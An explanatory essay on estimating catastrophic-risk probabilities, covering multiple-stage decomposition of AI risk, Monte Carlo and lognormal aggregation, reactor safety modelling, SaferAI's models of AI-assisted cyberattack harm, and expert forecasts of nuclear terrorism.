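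People may also avoid very high probabilities. If six steps should each be given 99%, the chance that all of them happen is about 94%, but someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 53%. Splitting a step in two then lowers the estimate even if it adds no new obstacle.

People tend to forget routes that are not on the list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. With the full diagram, they attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

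Carlsmith accepts that the six-premise figure is a lower bound for this reason. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy them by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares raises a more basic objection, that *survival* is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival required six developments with a 65% chance each, humanity would have only a 7.5% chance of surviving. The estimate can therefore depend largely on which outcome is split into steps.

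### The opposite biases

Estimating the whole outcome directly is also prone to error, including the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. A detailed story seems plausible partly because each event explains the next, which is a reason to distrust a direct estimate of a vivid catastrophe.

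Splitting a catastrophe into causes that could each be sufficient tends to raise the estimate of its probability, whereas splitting it into steps that must all happen tends to lower the estimate. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three answers added up to 73%.

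### Replies and checks

Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do need many steps. The fallacy is a reason to check a long decomposition, but it doesn't justify assuming that the true risk is higher.

One way to check an estimate is to merge some steps and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith's shorter version has three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence because Carlsmith was already used to the six-premise version, as he acknowledges. He also restated the premises as reasons why things will be fine, to reduce the effect of the wording.

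Another check is to compare the product with a direct estimate. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) surveyed 42 people from online forums interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that someone had invented human-level AI, and it added a premise to exclude deliberate misuse. Respondents' direct estimates of the risk averaged 23.2%, while their average answers on the premises multiplied to 18.7%. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The products are lower than the direct estimates, as the multiple-stage fallacy predicts, but the gap is far smaller than the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers. The same people gave both kinds of answer, so they may have tried to be consistent.

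Before judging each step, estimators can also describe a world in which the earlier steps have happened. They can estimate other routes to the outcome separately. If a six-step route and three other routes each have a 5% chance of succeeding, and all four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. When one cause affects several steps, a Bayesian network, which maps how events depend on one another, can represent this better than a single chain. These checks don't guarantee agreement, as rival calculations of the risks of nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents show.

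### From single numbers to distributions

Even a good list of factors can mislead if the estimator uses a single number for each. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) studies Fermi's question of why we see no other civilizations. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each should have produced many.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with a simplified case in which the chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the middle value, 0.1, for each factor gives a chance of 1 in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means an expected 100 civilizations and a chance of about 4 in 10⁴⁴ that the galaxy is empty.

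In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws a random value for each of the nine factors, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The galaxy is empty in 21% of the runs. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but the median is only about 9. A few runs with high values for most factors produce thousands of civilizations and pull up the average, while many runs produce hardly any.

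For a more realistic version, Sandberg and colleagues used the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilization remains detectable. They first drew each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates. The mean was 53 million civilizations and the median 100, with a 30% chance that the expected number was below one. When they used their own judgments of the scientific uncertainty, the mean was 27 million and the median 0.32. Most of the difference came from one factor, the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, which they thought uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. We therefore should not be very surprised if the galaxy is empty, although this result does not show that it is.

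### Why the mean and the median diverge

The product of many independent factors tends toward a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Take the six factors that were each uncertain by a factor of 3, and treat that range as a 90% interval. If the errors are independent, the mean of the product is about 4 times the median. If the errors move together, it is about 3,000 times the median. An analyst who reports "the estimate" without saying which one could be describing very different numbers. (For a probability, the gap can't grow without limit, because no probability can exceed 1.)

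The right summary depends on the question. The mean number of civilizations is little help in judging whether an empty galaxy is surprising, because that depends on how likely the number is to be near zero. A decision based on expected harm requires the mean, because it accounts for rare but enormous losses that barely affect the median. The mean is also the right summary when the uncertain quantity is the probability of a single event, such as an AI catastrophe.

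Suppose a firm thinks there is an even chance that its software has a serious flaw. The firm's risk of a £1 million breach this year is 20% with the flaw and 0.1% without it. The overall risk is the mean of the two, about 10%, so the expected loss is about £100,000 and insurance at £50,000 is well worth buying. The geometric mean of the odds, one of the formulas for combining experts' answers, gives only 1.6%. A firm that used this as its risk would expect to lose £16,000 and wrongly turn the insurance down.

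As in the earlier breach example, the firm still needs the spread to decide whether to investigate first. If a £5,000 test reveals whether the flaw exists, the firm can buy insurance only if the test finds it. Its expected cost then falls to about £30,500, including the expected loss from the small risk that remains when there is no flaw.

### Bates's reanalysis of AI risk

Bates applied Sandberg and colleagues' resampling method to the survey. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at or above 50%. Bates's headline figure, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%. The ordinary mean was about 9.7%.

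The results bunch at the low end because high and low answers do not cancel out. Raising an answer from 60% to the maximum of 100% increases the product by two thirds, but lowering it to 6% cuts the product to a tenth. Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, but that the risk is very high if we do not. Bates mainly advises funders to spend more on finding out which world we are in.

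That advice follows the same logic as the £5,000 test, but the 1.6% is not a good estimate of the overall risk. Critics pointed out that someone who bets on a catastrophe, or pays to prevent one, needs the ordinary mean. A 5% chance of being in a world where the risk is at least 50% adds at least 2.5 percentage points to that mean, which is more than the entire 1.6%. Bates replied that the distribution matters more than any single summary of it.

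The resampling also lowers the estimate, because it mixes different people's answers. If one respondent gives 10% for each of six premises and another gives 90%, their overall estimates are 1 in a million and 53%, which average to 27%. If the computer instead picks each answer from either person at random, the average result is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Most of these mixtures match nobody's view. Someone who thinks AI systems will be hard to align may, for the same reasons, think they will be hard to stop, and mixing the answers removes that connection, which could be real.

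When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the ordinary mean rose from about 9.7% to about 17%. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each premise raised the geometric mean to about 7%. The same small survey can produce estimates from 1.6% to 17%, depending on how the analyst averages the answers. Bates tested only Carlsmith's kind of model, in which every premise has to hold, so this range leaves out uncertainty about whether a single chain of premises is the right model.

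## Scenario modelling

Carlsmith's six premises describe a single route to disaster, but most harms can happen in several ways. A *scenario model* can combine many routes into one estimate.

"Scenario" can also mean a story about the future, such as an hour-by-hour account of a cyberattack on a hospital. Acting out the story may reveal that nobody on the night shift knows where to find the paper records. But the story can't show how large the risk is, because it follows one path and gives no probability for it.

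Many scenario models yield a *conditional projection*, an estimate of what would happen if some condition held. A *forecast* is an estimate of what will happen. "If criminals obtain this tool, yearly losses will rise by £4 million" is a conditional projection. Someone who thinks criminals have a 25% chance of obtaining the tool can turn this projection into a forecast, an expected rise of £1 million.

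### Trees, networks and random draws

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of a break-in to its computers. Its alarm catches 80% of intruders early. If the alarm fails, the firm can restore its data from backups 90% of the time. An *event tree* starts from the break-in and branches at each safeguard.

| Alarm | Backups | Chance per year | Loss | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
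| Works | Not needed | 10% × 80% = 8% | £10,000 | £800 |
| Fails | Work | 10% × 20% × 90% = 1.8% | £100,000 | £1,800 |
| Fails | Fail | 10% × 20% × 10% = 0.2% | £2,000,000 | £4,000 |

The expected yearly loss is £6,600, and most of it comes from the rarest outcome.

A *fault tree* works backward from a failure to its causes. The firm's backups fail only if it loses its local copy (a 50% chance) and can't use its remote copy. The remote copy is useless if the uploads have stopped (12%) or the storage company has lost the data (9%). If the causes are independent, the chance that the remote copy is useless is 12% + 9% − (12% × 9%), or 19.9%, and the chance that the backups fail is 50% × 19.9%, or about 10%.

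Failures often have a common cause, which a *Bayesian network* can represent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the firm has neglected its IT. In a neglected system, the alarm fails 60% of the time and the backups 30%. In a well-kept one, the figures are 10% and 5%. Overall, the alarm still fails 20% of the time and the backups 10%, but the chance that both fail after a break-in is now 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 4%, twice that in the event tree. The expected loss rises to £10,400. The firm can also reason backwards from a failure to its likely cause. If the alarm fails, the chance that the system is neglected rises from 20% to 60%, and the chance that the backups will fail doubles to 20%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends updating such networks as threats change, using expert opinion where historical data are scarce.

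Larger networks are hard to solve by hand, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates the firm's year many times with random draws. A run of 1,000 years would contain only about four £2 million losses, too few for a reliable average. A run of 100,000 years would contain about 400, give or take 20. If the firm doubts the 10% figure, analysts can draw the break-in rate at random first. With rates of 3%, 7% and 20% equally likely, the expected loss is about £3,100, £7,300 or £20,800, depending on which rate is drawn. Simulating more years reduces sampling error but can't correct a wrong input.

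### Paths that nobody listed

Leaving a path out of a model has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero. This is called the *completeness problem*. The firm's model has no branch for an employee who deletes everything on her last day. If there is a 0.5% chance of that each year, with the same £2 million loss, including it would add £10,000 to the expected annual loss and nearly double it. Better estimates for the alarm and the backups would not reveal the missing branch.

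An analyst can add a branch for everything else, but people tend to give it too little probability, as the experiment with the car that would not start showed. The formula for the chance that an argument is wrong can roughly correct for this, if anyone can estimate the risk from the missing paths. Leaving out safeguards makes the risk estimate too high. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looked back on years of reactor modelling, it listed failures that analysts had barely recognized in 1975, such as leaking pump seals and faults that disable several systems at once. It had also found new ways to recover from an accident.

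### The reactor record

Nuclear power has provided the longest test of scenario models. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 analysis, done before such models existed, of a hypothetical accident in which the cooling and containment systems all failed, killing 3,400 people. The US Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

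The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with a model. Sixty people, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on it for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt. By the 3/n rule, that record alone could rule out only rates above about 1.5% per reactor-year, which is 300 times the study's estimate. Nearly all the support for the lower rate therefore came from the model.

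Critics disagreed about whether the study's risk estimate was too low or too high. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the physicist Henry Kendall found in 1977 that the study had probably underestimated both the probability of accidents and their consequences. A review panel, the Lewis Committee, called the error bounds "greatly understated", and the NRC withdrew its support for part of the findings in 1979. An industry-side review, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but thought the average risk was probably 12 times too high. It accepted that the study might have underestimated the risk, but by a factor of less than 4. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, compared the estimate with operating experience and concluded that the estimate could not be too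 low.

The later record suggests it was. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The total depends on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima, Japan, are counted as one event or three.

| Rate per reactor-year | Events to expect in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years |
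|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (the 1975 estimate) | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 1 in 10,000 (a cautious later figure) | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1 in 4,000 (the 1975 estimate times five) | 2.5 to 3.75 |
| 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 (observed) | 3 to 5 |

The observed rate is four to ten times the estimate. The study put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of 5, so the observed rate is near or beyond the edge of that range. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more independent events would have been 1% to 4%. But the study covered American water-cooled designs, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of another type. Leaving Chernobyl out and counting Fukushima once gives two events, which would have had a 9% to 17% chance. The estimate was probably too low, but there are too few accidents to say by how much.

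It still seems to have done much better than the experts' poll. *Exploring the limits* also counts two to four large releases of radioactivity, a rate more than a hundred times the 1957 figure, although not all of them were as deadly as the accident the experts had considered.

The model was also useful for finding weak points. In the model, much of the risk came from seemingly minor faults, whereas regulators had concentrated on spectacular ones. In 1979, an accident that began with minor faults damaged a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The NRC now regulates using both modelled probabilities and engineering judgment. It advises caution about any modelled core-damage rate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, partly because the models leave out some events.

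### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

SaferAI, a research organisation, wants AI regulation to follow the same course. In December 2025 its researchers published models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, in the report by Murray and colleagues that introduced efficacy, volume and target uplift. The method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Split each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
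3. Estimate the baseline without AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI capability.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each level of capability.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo sampling in a Bayesian network.

The scenarios cover five levels of attacker, on a scale developed at RAND.

| Level | Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual amateurs | Invoice fraud by phishing |
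| 2 | One to three people | Data theft for extortion; sale of stolen access |
| 3 | Groups of about ten | Overloading of online services; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions | Sabotage of small infrastructure; sabotage of large infrastructure |
| 5 | The most capable states | Espionage |

For ransomware against small firms, the baseline is 10 groups × 200 attempts a year × a 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, each conditional on the one before. The $0.8 million combines recovery costs of about $650,000 with an average ransom of $165,000, assuming that 30% of victims pay $550,000. The researchers checked the estimate by calculating that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs, which seemed plausible.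 But the inputs are uncertain because criminals don't publish statistics. The range for the number of groups, from 1 to 40, would alone move the total from $10 million to $410 million.

*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* argues that AI companies need a baseline for cybercrime as a whole. A company that plans to act when its models raise cybercrime by 10% needs to know the total against which that 10% is measured.

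### From test scores to probabilities

SaferAI used two *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test tasks, to measure AI capability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or repair. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts how likely a given kind of attacker would be to complete a given step against a given kind of target, with an AI system that can solve every task up to a given point in that ranking.

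SaferAI consulted experts because no data connect a benchmark score to the success of a real attack. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a cruder conversion that multiplies a model's failure rate on a safety test by how common the tested situation is and how much harm each failure does.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part in a two-round study under the IDEA protocol. Each expert faced about 50 questions, based on ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. The study took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so the human panel covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

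On the scenario that both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because lower estimates on several factors compound, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's. Some of the human experts also made odd judgments. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

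When combining the answers, the computer draws all the values in each run from one expert. This avoids the mixing of different people's views that lowered Bates's estimate of AI risk.

### How much harm the models add

The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, which could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical system that solves the hardest tasks in both. The table gives some of the simulated experts' values for ransomware against small firms, with 90% intervals.

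| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% (50% to 80%) | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |
| Chance of disabling systems | 80% (60% to 90%) | 82% (69% to 93%) | 84% (69% to 95%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |

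Multiplying the most likely values for each step gives about an 11% chance of success with the AI of late 2025 and 14% with the hypothetical system, up from 6.4% in the baseline. Adding the extra groups and higher recovery costs, while holding attempts and ransoms constant, would bring expected harm to roughly 2.2 times the baseline with the AI of late 2025 and 4.4 times with the hypothetical system. This calculation is crude because it uses only the most likely values, while the full simulation samples from the whole ranges. Those ranges overlap so much that the values in the table can't establish a rise on their own.

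The AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing, and the hypothetical system raised the totals further. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts explained that AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers.

Part of the fall may come from the shape of the ranges. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the number of groups could be anything from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10, the mean is 13.5. Keeping 10 as the most likely value but narrowing the range to 5–15 lowers the mean to 10, a fall of 26%. The simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges this way.

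The researchers used *Shapley values*, which divide a joint effect among its contributors, to work out which factors caused each change. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its increase. If a tool triples the number of attackers and doubles their chance of success, the number of attackers accounts for ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 2), or 61% of the rise, and the chance of success for 39%. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. On the human panel's figures, most of the improvement in the chance of success with the AI of late 2025 came from one step, gaining higher privileges on a system the attacker has already entered. With the hypothetical system, the improvement was spread more evenly across the steps.

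### What the models leave out

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They are most concerned about the reliance on two benchmarks. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on, and they had to use puzzle-solving scores as a guide to ransom negotiations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps.

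AI progress has also made the late-2025 column out of date. No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released in 2026, solves 73% of them. The Decoder reports that AISI put the doubling time of AI's cyber capabilities at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and that new models then substantially exceeded the faster trend. Once a system masters both benchmarks, SaferAI's mapping cannot assign a higher level to a more capable system.

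In the models, defenders never respond and attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, with no developer safeguards. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimates. The models also leave out new kinds of attack and rely on the experts' intuition to account for rare, enormous losses, which tends to lower the estimates. SaferAI has not yet checked the results against records of real incidents.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that the modelled total is any better than an expert's direct answer to "how much damage will this system do?" An expert can consider how the factors affect each other, while SaferAI's models multiply them as if they were independent. For example, a sharp rise in profits would attract more criminals, and heavy losses would push firms to improve their defenses. Experts' agreement on the narrow questions also does little to support the total if they would reject the model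 that combines their answers.

SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind. It cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question improved judgments, but accepts that the results may not apply here. It also wants to know where the risk comes from, which a total doesn't show. The reactor record gives some support to modelling, but the reactor study covered machines, which don't respond to incentives to cause an accident. SaferAI plans to collect both kinds of estimate and compare them, which seems the right test.

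### Simpler conversions

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has built models with far fewer parts. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, and also surveys cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. It concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to produce elite-level attack software, self-spreading programs that destroy data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. Under the same condition, the survey's median probability of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and its median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

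*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the additional harm from a model like Mythos Preview at about $49.9 billion, compared with a statutory benchmark of $1 billion. The estimate is relative to a world without frontier AI and changes with the choice of baseline.

GovAI's work on bioterrorism starts from a test of people instead of software. Murray and colleagues describe how Righetti and Halstead took a hypothetical result, that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. They then estimated how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. A conversion of this kind can be as short as

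added deaths per year = attempts per year × added chance of success × chance that a success starts an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

With invented values of one attempt every ten years, an AI effect of 10 percentage points, 1 in 10 and a million deaths, the estimate is 1,000 expected deaths a year. The test supplies only the second value, which may not apply to attackers, who are not typical undergraduates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores, and this formula illustrates why. If an epidemic could kill anywhere from 10,000 to 10 million people, the estimate ranges from 10 to 10,000 deaths a year. Doubling the measured effect of AI would only double the estimate, so the size of the epidemic matters far more in this illustration than the test result.

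## How estimates have fared in security

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon, so any probability of nuclear terrorism has to come from judgment or a model. Published estimates range from better than even odds within a decade to 1 in 3.5 billion per attempt. Enough time has passed to check some forecasts experts made in the 2000s.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, gave these averages for the chance of an attack somewhere in the world:

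| Type of attack | 5 years, median | 5 years, mean | 10 years, median | 10 years, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| "Dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The nuclear question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists, although 79% of the respondents thought terrorists the likelier attackers.

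Lugar's press statement gave the mean, a 29% chance of a nuclear attack, and a disarmament group used it in the heading of its summary, *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (Acronym Institute, 2005). In an appendix of documents that cite the survey, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list one news story whose headline gave a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism. That was Lugar's upper figure for an attack of any of the four types. Lugar did not explain where it came from, and warned against simply compounding the separate answers because the risks are not independent. Compounding the ten-year medians as if they were independent gives 67%, so he may have reached the figure in roughly this way.

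The mean was so far above the median because a few respondents gave very high answers. Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year nuclear question said 100%, which contributed five of the mean's 29 percentage points. Another 13 answered between 50% and 59%, and these 17 people together account for at least 13 of the 29 points. Only one person answered in the forties and one in the sixties. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, suspect that many of the 13 said exactly 50%. Some of them may have meant "I don't know".

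Lugar chose the experts personally and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Few readers repeated the warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the survey, and only 14 reject its methods or results. Of the 94 that quote specific values, 14 mention how widely the answers varied. The respondents may also have been unusually worried. In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), Michael Krepon, who was one of them, quotes the political scientist Richard Betts as saying that those interested in the question are "those inclined to be worried about it".

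### What a quiet decade shows

Nobody carried out a nuclear attack in the ten years after the survey, so the median forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the mean forecast gets 0.085, where zero is perfect. The four people who said 100% score 1, and theirs are the only forecasts the outcome proves wrong.

For everyone else, the outcome is weak evidence. If in 2005 you thought the right probability was equally likely to be 20% or 1%, a decade without an attack should raise your confidence in the 1% figure only from 50% to 55%, because that outcome had an 80% chance in the first case and a 99% chance in the second. Booker and colleagues did a similar calculation using the full spread of the experts' answers, and the mean fell from 29.2% to 23.2% after the decade without an attack.

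Booker and colleagues still call the experts poor predictors, but the nuclear result doesn't justify that conclusion. By their own calculation, there was a 61% chance of fifteen years without a nuclear attack if the five-year mean of 16.4% was right and stayed the same. Krepon made a similar mistake at the end of 2009, joking that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to be valid. The five-year medians implied a 52% chance that none of the four types of attack would happen, if the types were independent.

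Booker and colleagues count no attacks of any of the four types since 2005. If the survey's ten-year medians were right, the chance of a decade without any such attack was 33%, or higher if the risks tend to rise and fall together. The count also depends on definitions, because the survey did not say how many deaths made a chemical attack "major", and insurgents in Iraq have used chlorine bombs that might qualify.

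A forecast of a high yearly risk is easier to test. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), the political scientist John Mueller reports that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% per year. If the risk had stayed at 20%, the chance of no such explosion would have been 11% over ten years and 1.4% over nineteen. Garwin's figure was probably too high, unless the risk fell soon afterwards.

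Other forecasts include conditions that make them hard to prove wrong. In 2004 the Harvard scholar Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade was more likely than not "on the current path". Mueller points out that if no attack happens, people can always conclude that the path changed.

### Counting new nuclear states

Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The answer turned out to be one, North Korea, which carried out its first test in 2006. (It would be zero if North Korea already had a working weapon when the experts replied.)

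| Period | Median forecast | Mean forecast | Outcome | Respondents whose forecast was too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | At least half of 83 |
| 10 years | 4 | 4.0 | 1 | 69 of 77 |
| 20 years | 6 | 7.5 | 1 | 60 of 63 |

These forecasts are much more informative than the one about a nuclear attack, because a count can miss by a little or a lot. If countries acquire weapons independently and at a steady average rate, the number that do so follows a *Poisson distribution*. When the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k is

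P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

If the right number of new nuclear states to expect over twenty years was six, the chance of exactly one was about 1.5%. If the right number was one, the chance was 37%. The outcome therefore favors an expectation of one over six by about 25 to 1, whereas the decade without an attack favored an estimate of 1% over one of 20% by only 1.24 to 1.

The true ratio is probably smaller than 25 to 1. One country's bomb may lead its neighbors to build their own, so the number of new nuclear states could vary more than it would under a Poisson distribution. The same twenty years also settle all three forecasts, so they are not three separate tests.

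A warning can also turn out false because it prompted people to act. Lugar published the survey to encourage work against proliferation, but Booker and colleagues found little direct evidence that it changed minds or policy. Other efforts against proliferation may have helped. However, experts had been making the same kind of error for decades. The Cato Institute cites a 1958 prediction that nuclear powers would multiply rapidly by the mid-1960s, and John F. Kennedy's warning that there might be "ten, fifteen, twenty" by 1964. Five countries had nuclear weapons by the end of that year.

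The experts' pessimism about proliferation is a reason to lower their estimate of a nuclear attack too, but it doesn't show by how much, since skill at one type of question often doesn't carry over to another.

### Bunn's 29%

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, used a Fermi decomposition instead of a poll. He assumed that two terrorist groups were capable of trying to get a bomb and that each had a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt, which gives 0.6 attempts a year.

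In the model, a group can try theft by outsiders, theft with the help of insiders, the black market, or a transfer from a government. Bunn multiplied the chance that a group would choose each route by the chance that the route would work, and added up the results:

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
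| Theft with insiders' help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Transfer from a government | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% |

(For the last route, the published sum misprints 0.05 as 0.5, but its final result is correct.) A group that succeeds then has a 40% chance of ending up with a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt leads to an attack is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%. From this,

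yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 3.4%

ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ ≈ 29%

Bunn notes that the match with the mean in Lugar's survey is a coincidence. The match does little to support either figure, because slightly different but equally plausible inputs would have given a different answer. For example, Bunn counts three to six known attempts over the previous fifteen years, and says that these alone would suggest a yearly chance of 10% to 20% per group. The 30% allows for undetected attempts. Using 10% to 20% instead gives a ten-year risk of 11% to 21%.

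Bunn describes the inputs as one plausible set, says that the risk cannot be calculated reliably, and concedes that some of the values may be too high. Halving both the chance of acquiring a weapon or material and the chance of turning it into a working bomb lowers the ten-year risk to 8%. Bunn also warns that the choice of model usually introduces more uncertainty than the choice of inputs, but does not try to measure that uncertainty.

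The model is mainly meant to compare policies, and one of the comparisons contains a mistake. Bunn reports that a counterterrorism policy that eliminates a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40% would lower the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. But the calculation applies the 40% cut to the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance per attempt. The correct result is about 15%. Bunn's other example, better security for nuclear materials, lowers the risk to 14%, so the two policies are almost equally effective, although the published figures make counterterrorism look clearly better. The mistake is easy to find because Bunn shows every step.

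### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller thinks the chance that terrorists will build and use a nuclear bomb is "vanishingly small". He lists twenty barriers that a group would have to overcome, from finding a source of material to keeping every member loyal for months or years. A group with a 50% chance at each barrier has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of overcoming all twenty (0.5²⁰). If the chance at each is one in three, the result is about 1 in 3.5 billion. Mueller considers even one in three generous to the terrorists, but he calls the exercise tentative and perhaps only illustrative.

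Mueller's figures are for one attempt, whereas Bunn's 29% is for a decade, with six attempts expected under the model. The table puts them on the same basis.

| | Bunn | Mueller, 1 in 2 per barrier | Mueller, 1 in 3 per barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 in 18 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| Chance of an attack with six attempts | 29% | 1 in 175,000 | 1 in 580 million |
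| Average chance per barrier, if there are twenty | 87% | 50% | 33% |

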